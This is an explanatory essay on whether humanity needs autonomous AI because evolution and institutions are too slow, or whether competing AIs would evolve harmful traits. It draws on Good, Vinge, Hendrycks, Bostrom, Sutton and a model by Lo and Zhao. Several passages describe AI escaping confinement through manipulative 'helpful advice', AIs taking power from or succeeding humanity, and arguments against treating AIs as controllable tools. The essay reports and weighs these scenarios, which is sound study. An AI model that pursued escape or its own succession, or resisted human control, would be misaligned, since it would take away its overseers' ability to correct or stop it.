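# Whether to build autonomous AI or rely on slower evolutionary processes

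## What do "evolution", "autonomous AI" and "too slow" mean in this debate?

Autonomous AI is artificial intelligence that pursues goals over many steps without a person approving each one. Some thinkers hold that humanity needs very capable autonomous AI because biological evolution, cultural change and institutional reform are too slow to deal with the dangers and losses people face. Others reply that many such systems, competing with one another, would themselves begin to evolve, and that the traits that spread fastest among them might harm people. The disagreement bears on whether, when and how to build such systems.

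Supporters of building autonomous AI use "evolution" to mean a slow process that machines are expected to overtake, while opponents use it to mean a fast process that competing machines might start. Both arguments rely on the theory of natural selection.

### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs when its members vary, pass on their traits and multiply at different rates. Most short statements of it go back to the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who in *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

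1. Variation: individuals differ in their bodies, their physiology and their behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that the heredity principle is too strict in this form. Suppose tall people have more children than short people, and height runs in families. Average height will rise in the next generation even if tall and short people in that generation have equally many children. The principle only needs to require that the trait be heritable, as later versions of the recipe do, including Lewontin's own.

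"Fitness" means the rate at which a variant multiplies relative to its rivals, and is not a term of praise. It depends on when organisms reproduce as well as how many offspring they leave. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that each split into two, one type after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, but the quick type doubles daily while the slow type grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day. Starting from one of each, there are 1,024 of the quick type and 32 of the slow type after ten days.

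Nothing in Lewontin's recipe restricts the theory to living things. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and said that cultural inheritance would do. He also didn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random, and that a sharp line between natural selection and selection by a breeder serves no theoretical purpose in biology.

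Milk digestion in European adults is a biological example of evolution. Infants digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme that most people stop producing after childhood. Some people carry a gene variant that keeps production going, which supplies the variation. Children inherit the variant from their parents. Carriers also left more descendants, and *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* suggests this was probably because milk gave them an advantage when food ran short. The variant spread because all the conditions for evolution were present.

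In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the fullest attempt to apply the same list to AI agents. Agents may differ in their goals, their models of the world and their ability to plan. Traits carry over when a developer customises an earlier agent, when one agent imitates another, or when a new system trains from scratch on an architecture and data that worked before. People will copy some agents more than others, such as those that are more accurate or cheaper to run. Hendrycks's argument requires only some resemblance between one version and the next. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also requires variation to stay within bounds for adaptations to build up. A field that reinvented its systems from nothing every year would not meet that condition, but Hendrycks argues that rapid progress consists of many small steps,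 each close to the one before.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the ancestry of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and adapt one another's work. One family, descended from a language model released by IBM, has 147 members over five generations, but only two of the eighteen models derived directly from the original had descendants of their own. Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did. However, siblings (models adapted from the same parent) resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would not produce this pattern, which arises because developers who adapt a model tend to change it in the same direction. About 15 per cent of the adapted models carried a different licence from their parent, and 23 per cent did a different task.

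This is good evidence that a population of AI models can show variation, inheritance and unequal copying. It is weaker evidence about agents, and weaker still about dangerous ones. People did all the copying, and Laufer and colleagues compared labels and documentation, such as a model's licence, language and task, without measuring how the models behave. They found trends towards looser licences, English and shorter documentation.

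Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that an inspector would have to check whether a system of agents can start new copies of itself, whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in those copies, whether it can rewrite or retrain itself, and whether rewards, benchmark scores or sales decide which versions continue. The inspector would also check what the system can reach in the outside world, from web browsers to cloud computers and robots. Two products that run on the same model can differ a great deal on these points.

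*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, uses its title term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control copying, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which that control weakens. Lewontin's conditions for evolution can hold in both.

### Three speeds of change

The debate compares natural selection on genes with two other kinds of change. Cultural evolution is change in ideas, practices and institutions as they are copied and varied, and some succeed more than others. In directed improvement, an intelligent agent deliberately generates variants, tests them and chooses which to keep. Lo and Zhao (2026) model a version of this, which they call agent-directed evolution, in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*.

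| | What varies | What the next round inherits | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological evolution | Genes | Copies of the parents' genes, with random mutations | A generation: between two and three decades in humans |
| Cultural evolution | Ideas, practices, institutions | Whatever people learn, imitate or write down, including improvements made within a lifetime | No fixed length: hours for a rumour, a generation or more for a custom |
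| Directed improvement | Designs, programs, strategies | The variants that passed a test, with the lessons of those that failed | As long as it takes to make and test a variant |

The spread of adult milk digestion is among the fastest genetic changes on record in humans. Geneticists compared Bronze Age people from the Tollense valley in northern Germany with the region's present inhabitants. About 90 per cent of the present inhabitants can digest milk as adults, but the ability was far rarer in the Bronze Age group, which lived not many more than 120 generations earlier, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Lactose tolerance spread throughout Europe in only a few thousand years*. Under very strong selection, one useful variant therefore took roughly three thousand years to go from rare to common.

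Most variants move more slowly. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people and found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly made a variant more or less common in roughly the past ten thousand years. The median selection coefficient, which measures how much faster one variant multiplies than its alternative, was 0.86 per cent. At that rate, by their equation and their figure of 29 years to a generation, a variant needs close to 15,000 years to go from a tenth of the gene pool to half of it. This calculation assumes steady selection, but Akbari and colleagues think the pressures shifted over time.

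Their data also show why "evolved" should not be read as "improved". A variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease climbed from almost nothing to about 20 per cent in the last four thousand years, presumably because it protected its carriers against some infection.

In the case of milk, culture changed before genes did. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) draws on about 7,000 fat residues from ancient pottery, collected at more than 550 sites, and shows that milk use was widespread in Europe from the Neolithic period on. Smithsonian Magazine reports that regular milk drinking began around 9,000 years ago, and that the gene variant for lactase persistence first appeared some 4,000 years later in a sample of DNA from more than 1,700 prehistoric people. Herders could teach their neighbours to keep and milk animals without waiting for a mutation.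 But cultural fitness, like genetic fitness, does not imply merit. Hendrycks gives the example of Nazism, an ideology that spread quickly and led to the deaths of millions of the people it claimed to serve.

A recent example of directed improvement is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids and are the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI announced a result on 8 September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents worked at once through many rounds of variation and selection, trying different formulations, sharing what they found and building on the promising attempts. They reached a solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 putting it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

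Directed improvement does not require AI. Engineers and plant breeders have practised it for a long time, and the boundary between it and cultural evolution is blurry. With web browsers, another of Hendrycks's examples, programmers deliberately design each release, sometimes weekly, but millions of users decide which browser survives. Natural selection does not need random variation, so it can also act on deliberate designs. If AI agents design their successors and the successors then compete for users, computing power or money, directed improvement supplies the variants and selection determines which ones survive. Hendrycks expects such generations to shrink to minutes, compared with decades for a human generation, and he argues that the number of generations matters more than the number of years. The Hugging Face families, with their handful of generations, are nowhere near what he forecasts.

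Calling a process "too slow" implies a deadline. A century spans three or four human generations. On the figures of Akbari and colleagues, a variant with the median advantage and a frequency of 50 per cent today would reach about 50.4 per cent in a hundred years, and one as strongly favoured as the coeliac variant would reach only 52 per cent. Genetic evolution is therefore too slow to help against a danger expected this century. Culture is harder to judge because its speed varies so much. A law can pass in a week or stall for fifty years, so anyone who calls cultural or institutional change too slow has to specify both the change and the danger.

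### Autonomy, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Autonomy comes in degrees. A program that answers one question and stops has very little. An agent has a good deal if it is told to plan a marketing campaign and then commissions the work, spends the budget and revises the plan without anyone checking in between.

Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all domains. The term describes a system's abilities, while autonomy describes what a system is permitted to do and how it acts, so a system can have one without the other. A superintelligent system could be limited to answering questions, and a large group of autonomous agents with ordinary abilities might still cause trouble. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the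 mammals it infects despite having no intelligence.

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system improves itself and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Lo and Zhao trace discussion of the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and cite small-scale working examples. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, AI agents modify their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations.

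The intelligence explosion is the conjecture that recursive self-improvement could take AI from roughly human level to superintelligence in a short time, because each improvement would make the next one come sooner or count for more. Recursive self-improvement alone does not guarantee this. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits within two years. If each round instead takes twice as long as the last, because the easy gains came first, ten rounds take 1,023 years.

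### The two claims

One claim is that existing genetic, cultural and institutional processes are too slow to meet humanity's needs by the deadlines it faces, so people need autonomous AI. The other is that once many autonomous AIs vary, get copied and must beat one another to survive, this competition selects for traits that harm people.

It may be true both that institutions are too slow to prevent some catastrophe and that releasing many competing AIs to deal with it would be a bad idea. Someone who accepts both claims has to ask whether people can get help from AIs without the competition between them.

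## Why would anyone think survival or progress requires autonomous AI?

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, made one of the strongest claims that people need advanced AI. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He meant what is now called a superintelligence, which he expected to set off an intelligence explosion. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

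The paper never argues for its opening sentence. Most of it concerns neural networks, memory and the meaning of words, and Good's reasons come in a short passage on what the machine would be worth. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested a million times as much for a machine that would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". He thought machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". He also admitted that the value might be negative ("the sign is uncertain"), since the human race could become redundant.

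Three years earlier, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* had gone into more detail. Machines would take on the hardest problems of science, and fields such as medicine "would make giant strides every month". The machines would also give political and economic advice, which would be needed because the end of disease would cause overpopulation and efficient robots would cause unemployment. Good wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would confer by satellite and decide to join together. His guess for the date was 1978.

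Neither text names the danger that the machine was meant to save people from. Barrat's own guess, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, is the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. This is reasonable, as Good first gave talks on the subject in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis.

Barrat also found that Good had changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award and asked him for a biography. Writing in the third person, Good attributed his sentence about survival to the Cold War and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought people could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and added, "He thinks we are lemmings." The note is too short to contain much of an argument, but it shows how his opinion had changed since 1962, when he expected the rival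 machines of two superpowers to merge peacefully.

Economists have since modelled that worry. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Below a critical market size, the firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. The model leaves more room for intervention than Good's note does, because consolidation, regulation of resources, binding commitments and cautious public entry into the race all improve outcomes in some settings.

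### The argument in four premises

Good never set out his argument in steps. A version that takes in his reasons and those of later writers would run as follows:

1. Serious problems arrive faster than people and institutions can adapt to them.
2. Better thinking would solve those problems.
3. Only autonomous AI can supply that thinking in time.
4. The danger that AI brings is smaller than the danger it removes.

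If all four are true, people should build autonomous AI soon. An argument from progress has the same structure, but its concern is slow cures rather than catastrophes. The main harm of delay is then that people die waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when to build superintelligence from the standpoint of people now alive.

**Do problems arrive faster than people adapt?** *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Ord put the chance from all natural causes combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. These are one person's careful judgements, and nobody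 can check them against a record. But if they are even roughly right, the dangers that arrive faster than people adapt are mainly those that come from new technology.

That creates a difficulty, because advanced AI would speed up new technology. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks readers to imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. Those ten years would bring the structure of DNA and the theory of computation, but also assault rifles and jet aircraft. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a model of economic growth under transformative AI, faster growth raises the yearly chance of extinction unless the AI also works to reduce such risks. This result depends on the assumption that the hazard rises with consumption, so it isn't evidence that growth is dangerous. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) is more hopeful.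 It puts the chance that faster science can reduce existential risk at about 50:50, and says the evidence that faster science adds meaningfully to extinction risk is weak.

AI could shorten both the time people need to solve a problem and the warning they get before it arrives. If problems and solutions both came ten times as fast, but the people who have to approve, pay for and carry out the solutions still worked at their old pace, they would fall further behind.

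Better thinking would solve some of these problems. A disease with no known cure is a problem of knowledge. But knowledge isn't enough to end an arms race, since the governments that built up nuclear arsenals never lacked people who could explain how to reduce them. Good partly recognized this in 1962, when he wrote that the machines' advice would work if it was sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He was joking, but he was also conceding that somebody has to be willing to take the advice.

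Problems also differ in how easily anyone can tell a good answer from a bad one. The OpenAI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations could use a proof checker to test their result, but there is no proof checker for a disarmament treaty. An editor's note printed with Good's 1962 chapter added that some scientific problems might take even a very good AI a long time, and that human scientists might sometimes have the advantage because they draw on experiences that do not translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, now looks like a poor one, but the point doesn't depend on it.

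The usual argument that survival or progress requires autonomous AI is about speed. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the classic version in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that most animals adapt little faster than natural selection can work, because for them "the world acts as its own simulator". Bad variants die, and the species adapts over generations. People can instead imagine an action, see that it would end badly and not do it. Vinge wrote that people solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection" by running such "what if's" in their heads. He argued that machines that run these simulations much faster still would bring about another change of the same size.

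Vinge's argument convincingly explains why thinking beats waiting for mutations, although he did not measure the "thousands". It is a weaker argument for needing machines, because people already have this advantage over natural selection. The case for necessity depends on the gap between machine thought and human thought, for which Vinge offered only an analogy. He also warned against treating speed as the whole of intelligence. He doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to get through a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight.

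Vinge argued that superhuman AI would come, not that anyone needed to build it. He expected it between 2005 and 2030 and thought that human extinction was one possible result. He criticised Good for passing over the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than people are the tools of rabbits. His main point was that no ban would hold, because the military and economic advantages of automation are so great that a country which forbids it "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

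The claim that only autonomous AI would suffice is also hard to defend. Good's fallback in 1962 was specially bred men and women of genius, and Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence with computers was probably easier than building pure AI. Either alternative would have to be fast enough.

The other premises don't require autonomy either. A machine can do the thinking needed to design a vaccine and then hand the design to a committee. Good's machine of 1962 was an "oracle" for the United Nations, and the robots it designed took orders from people. The case for letting AI act on its own has to be that human approval is too slow. An AI that produces a plan every minute but waits a week for a signature can act no faster than people approve its plans. The delay matters a lot when the danger also moves quickly, as a computer virus does, but little when the danger unfolds over decades.

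Vinge gave another reason to expect autonomy. He thought rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than machines without them, so people competing with one another would choose the freer and more dangerous kind. He also thought confinement would fail, and compared it to locking up a person whose masters think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have plenty of time to come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to escape. If Vinge was right, people who set out to build an obedient oracle may end up with an autonomous system anyway. That would make the project more dangerous, but it isn't a reason to think the project is necessary.

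### Dangers that accumulate and dangers run once

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of risk that bear on whether AI would remove more danger than it creates. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts, while a step risk comes from making a transition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. If nobody learns to deflect them, the chance that one hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029. Creating the first superintelligence is the standard example of a step risk.

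The two add up differently. Let r be the chance of catastrophe in one year, and assume that it stays the same and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − r, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − r)^T. The chance that catastrophe strikes at some point in those T years is therefore:

1 − (1 − r)^T

If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent (r = 0.001), the formula gives a total risk over 1,000 years of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Building a superintelligence looks much safer if it carries a single 10 per cent risk and, if all goes well, ends the other dangers. Over 50 years, though, the same yearly risk comes to only about 5 per cent, half the risk of building.

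| Yearly risk | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Time to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.15% | 0.3% | 3% | about 3,500 years |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63% | about 105 years |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | over 99.99% | about 10 years |

The conclusion depends on the yearly risk, the time horizon and the size of the step risk. The 10 per cent figure is Ord's estimate of the risk from AI this century. McAleese also cites two surveys of experts, one with an average of 18 per cent and the other with a median of 5 per cent. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the cumulative risk of waiting exceeds a 5 per cent step risk after 51 years and an 18 per cent step risk after almost 200.

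This calculation compares building a superintelligence today with never building one. Most people who want to wait intend to build it later, so they face both the risk of waiting and the risk of building it. Waiting 50 years at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, then building it at a risk of 10 per cent, gives a total risk of 14.4 per cent, against 10 per cent for building it now. Waiting therefore increases the total risk unless safety research during those 50 years cuts the risk of building it to below about 5.4 per cent. According to the EA Forum page, step risks, which come from the transition itself, create no presumption for or against postponing it.

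McAleese tries to quantify this trade-off. From Ord's estimates, he calculates that natural dangers, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage carry a combined existential risk of about 0.003 per cent a year. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay would then remove some 300 times as much risk as it adds, and he concludes that humanity could wait 1,000 years without these dangers adding much risk. McAleese calls the guesses very uncertain, but even if a year of research lowered the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, waiting would still remove more risk than these dangers add.

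Waiting can make building a superintelligence more dangerous, because as computers get cheaper, more teams can afford to build one, including some with no money for safety work. McAleese calls this a hardware overhang. The state risk, meaning the danger of staying at our present stage, may also be higher than it looks. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online discussion of Bostrom's book, reports an objection by Kenzi Amodei based on the "Great Filter", the idea that something stops nearly all matter from giving rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. If the filter usually strikes at about our stage, staying there is more dangerous than Bostrom supposed. A hostile superintelligence is unlikely to be the filter, because it could spread through space just as its makers might have. The filter could instead lie in the distant past, for example at the origin of life, in which case it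 would not threaten anyone now.

Humanity survived the 61 years from 1965, when Good wrote, to 2026, but that isn't enough to establish the annual risk. The chance of surviving that long was 94 per cent if the risk was 0.1 per cent a year, and still 54 per cent if it was 1 per cent a year.

McAleese thinks the best reason for haste is that introducing other technologies also carries risks. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen dangers another 1 in 30, and other human-made dangers 1 in 50. Together these come to about 8 per cent, close to his 10 per cent for AI. If a safe superintelligence came first, it could protect people from the other dangers, leaving only the 10 per cent risk from AI. If it came last, people would face all of these risks, a total of about 17.6 per cent.

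Ord's 10 per cent estimate already assumes a serious effort to make AI safe, and rushing to build AI first would cut that effort short. On these figures, putting AI first has no benefit once haste pushes the risk from AI above 17.6 per cent, and McAleese's guess for 2022 was nearly three times that. Bostrom's preferred policy, differential technological development, avoids the problem by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but it needs international coordination that may not be available.

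All these calculations treat AI as a one-time risk. McAleese argues that after the first superintelligence, either the catastrophe has happened or an AI with good aims can prevent any further ones. That may not be true in a world of many competing AIs. If new systems keep appearing and changing, each year brings another chance that a harmful one escapes control, which makes AI a state risk. McAleese allows for an extreme case of this, in which anyone can build a superintelligence on a personal computer.

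Suppose that the transition to autonomous AI carries a 10 per cent risk, that the AIs then remove every older danger, and that competition among them adds a new risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Over 1,000 years the total risk is 67 per cent, slightly worse than the 63 per cent for never building them. The long horizon was the strongest argument for building AI, but under these assumptions it counts against building. Anyone who relies on that horizon has to explain why the danger from AI would stop after the transition.

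### AI as a successor

Some people welcome advanced AI as the next stage of evolution and think it should eventually take over from humanity. This succession view often appears alongside the argument that humans need AI, but it doesn't make that claim and has a different aim. If AI wiped people out, that would prove wrong those who wanted it for human survival, but not necessarily those who wanted a successor.

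The roboticist Hans Moravec held an early version of this view. According to *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014), he expected robotic corporations to overrun humanity and take its resources, and suggested that people think of these descendants as their "mind children". The economist Robin Hanson made the related point that generations of humans also compete for resources, and that the old usually want to control the values of the young, but the values of the young win in the end.

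Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped develop reinforcement learning (training machines by trial and reward), is a prominent supporter of this view today. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable, though he left open whether the successors would be AIs or humans augmented by AI. His argument has four steps: humanity has no government or consensus that could arrange things otherwise, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

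Sutton's reasons for welcoming this are separate from his reasons for expecting it. He said that people, animals and plants are "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, make intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. Designed minds would be the first that their makers understood and could change at will, and they would design others in turn. He placed the shift to design fourth among "four great stages of the universe", after dust and stars, planets, and life, and said that "we should be proud" of bringing it about. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he says that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he called the likely outcome an "unalloyed good", though he thought it was several decades away.

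He also makes a moral argument for autonomy. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he told an audience that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, and that in some contexts it might be fitting to regard them as citizens. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving vehicles. This argument concerns what people might owe to the machines, so someone could accept it while believing that humans would do perfectly well without AI.

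The main reply is that intelligence does not guarantee good aims. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that a capable mind can seek the best plan for any goal, and point out that plenty of people are clever but immoral, or decent but not clever. So even those willing to sacrifice humanity to something greater "would still have to put in hard work" to create it. Otherwise, the successor might be a mass of computers calculating the decimals of pi. Muehlhauser and Bostrom also criticize Moravec's family metaphor, comparing the successors to children who kill and eat their parents.

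This reply applies to Sutton's fourth step, that intelligent things gain resources and power. That is a claim about which variants win, and winning in evolution doesn't show merit. Sutton could answer that he never equated winning with merit, and he did say in the interview that the outcomes range from good to bad. But then we can't conclude that "we should be proud" until we know which outcome is coming. Bostrom has also criticised the more general assumption that evolution can be trusted to produce something valuable.

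Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument but questioned whether people should welcome AIs taking power. He said that calling AIs our offspring does little to settle the question, because people would rightly worry about handing power even to a future generation of humans if they expected it to be Nazis. Sutton replied that most people have little say over the world now, that he thinks its condition is "pretty bad", and that humanity should avoid feeling entitled. Patel compared the situation to raising children, saying that good parents don't plan their children's careers but do try to make them honest and unwilling to do harm.

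Muehlhauser and Bostrom don't want to fix present human values in place forever. They note that if the ancient Greeks had built superintelligent machines with Greek values, the result would have been a tragedy from a modern point of view, since the Greeks kept slaves. They suggest that machines might work out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser. This leaves room for successors who are better than us, which is much of what Sutton hopes for, but someone would have to point them in that direction.

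By the end of the interview, Sutton had accepted part of this. He agreed that people should teach general principles to whatever comes after them, and added that "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people". That condition is hard to reconcile with his first step, because people who have no way of agreeing on how the world should be run have no obvious way of agreeing to hand it over.

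## How much faster is directed improvement than natural selection?

Vinge wrote that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, but he never measured the difference. Lo and Zhao built a model for calculating such a difference. They put the same population into the same changed environment three times and count the generations it needs to recover with natural selection alone, with selection plus learning that parents pass on, and with both of these plus a deliberate search for better behaviour.

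### Two actions and an uncertain environment

Every individual in the model takes one of two actions. For example, a bird can nest in a valley or on a hill. In a dry season, each valley nest produces m young and each hill nest fails, and in a wet season the reverse happens. Each generation has one season, which is the same for all the birds and is dry with probability p, regardless of earlier seasons.

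The birds in a lineage inherit a behaviour f, the probability that any one of them nests in the valley. In a large lineage, a fraction f of the birds will therefore nest there. The lineage grows by a factor of mf in a dry season and m(1 − f) in a wet one. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, Lo and Zhao average its logarithm to get the growth rate:

growth rate = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

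The growth rate is highest when f equals p. If four seasons in five are dry, the fastest-growing lineage puts four fifths of its nests in the valley. Any single bird does better nesting in the valley, but a lineage that always nests there dies out in the first wet season.

Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently from the best one:

regret = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

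This formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Here it compares the probabilities of the weather with those built into the birds' behaviour. Regret is zero only when the two match. For small errors, doubling the error makes the regret about four times as large. A gambler who bets according to the wrong probabilities loses growth in the same way.

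If p = 0.8 and f = 0.5, the regret is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.193 per generation, so the best lineage outgrows the other by about 21 per cent a generation in the long run. A lineage can also put too many nests in the valley, even though the valley is the better bet. With 95 per cent of its nests there, its regret is 0.14.

### How a rare variant spreads

Suppose that dry and wet seasons used to be equally common, and that four in five are now dry. Nearly all the birds still split their nests evenly, but one in a million already has the new best behaviour, f = 0.8. A dry season multiplies the ratio of adapted birds to the rest by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and a wet season multiplies it by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Eight dry seasons and two wet ones together multiply it by 6.9. To reach parity from one in a million, the ratio has to grow a millionfold, which takes:

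log(1,000,000) / 0.193 ≈ 72 generations

For a species with 25-year generations, like humans, that is about 1,800 years. The adapted lineage makes up less than 1 per cent of the population for the first two thirds of that time.

Theorem 1 in Lo and Zhao gives the general rule that, when the adapted lineage is rare, the expected wait grows in proportion to log(1/q₀)/Δ, where q₀ is the lineage's starting share and Δ is the regret of the old behaviour. In the example, a lineage ten times rarer needs 12 more generations. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. If no bird has the adapted behaviour, the wait never ends, because the model has no mutation to introduce it.

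The example makes natural selection look faster than it usually is. The model assumes large lineages, but a real variant with few carriers often disappears because they happen to leave no offspring. An advantage of 0.193 is also far larger than usual in human evolution. At the pace of the median variant in the ancient-DNA study by Akbari and colleagues, the same increase would take roughly 93,000 years.

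### Adding inheritance of what parents learn

In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1991) predicted that artificial organisms would evolve extremely fast because their reproduction would be partly under conscious control. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had wrongly believed that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. Farmer and Belin argued that his theory does fit culture, because people pass on what they learn. Within perhaps fifty thousand years, culture had enabled humans to reach the Moon.

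Farmer and Belin expected a further acceleration once organisms could edit their own designs. A giraffe with this ability, for example, would realise that a longer neck would be useful and engineer one for its offspring. Human designers would do the editing at first, as they already do with the blueprints of cars, and the organisms might later take over. Farmer and Belin did not calculate how much faster this would be, but Lo and Zhao, who credit them with the idea, did.

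In the Lamarckian version of the model, each generation of the maladapted lineage closes a fixed fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and passes the result on. λ reflects both how much individuals learn and how much of that reaches their offspring. If λ is 0.1, a gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.27, then to 0.243. According to Theorem 2, regret falls at a long-run rate of −2 log(1 − λ), which depends only on learning. The seed penalty disappears because the lineage can improve without a better one replacing it.

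For the birds, learning at λ = 0.1 cuts regret to 1 per cent of its starting value in 24 generations, even if no bird starts with the right behaviour. Selection alone takes about 85 generations when one bird in a million starts with it.

### Adding deliberate search

In each generation of the agent-directed version, the agent produces n variants of its behaviour before it learns. Each variant closes a random share, between zero and ρ, of the remaining gap to the best behaviour. An evaluator identifies the variant that closes the most, and the agent keeps it and learns from there. If the chosen variant closes 40 per cent of the gap, 60 per cent is left, and learning at λ = 0.1 reduces this to 54 per cent.

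Lo and Zhao compared the three versions in 200,000 simulated histories. In these, the probability of the first environmental state rises from 0.4 to 0.6, one individual in 10,000 starts out adapted, λ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5. The table gives the average number of generations needed.

| Regret remaining | Selection alone | Selection and learning | With search, 1 variant | With search, 5 variants | With search, 10 variants |
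|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

Learning reaches 1 per cent regret nearly 7 times as fast as selection alone, and search with a single variant reaches it 23 times as fast. Most of learning's advantage comes from avoiding the seed penalty. Selection takes 125 generations to reduce regret to 10 per cent, mostly because the adapted lineage must first become common. It then needs only 35 more to reach 0.1 per cent, compared with 22 for learning. The speed advantage of directed improvement therefore depends on how rare the right behaviour was at the start, and any single figure for it should be quoted with that initial rarity.

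Theorem 4 ranks search above learning and learning above selection, provided that λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which means that learning closes the gap faster than selection spreads the adapted lineage. The simulations narrowly meet this condition, with a threshold of 0.078 and a λ of 0.1. The birds do not meet it, because their threshold is 0.175, so selection has the higher long-run rate in their case. Learning still reaches the 1 per cent mark far sooner, and selection would overtake it only after regret had fallen below a trillionth of its starting value. The condition matters more in practice when the adapted lineage is already common, because selection then proceeds without a long delay.

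Each additional variant helps, but less than the one before. With λ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, one variant per generation leaves about 44 per cent of the regret in the long run, and unlimited variants still leave 20 per cent. No variant can close more than half the gap, so adding more only makes it more likely that one comes close to that limit. If ρ equals 1, there is no such limit, but the nth variant adds only 1/n as much as the first, so ten thousand variants give slightly less than ten times the gain of one.

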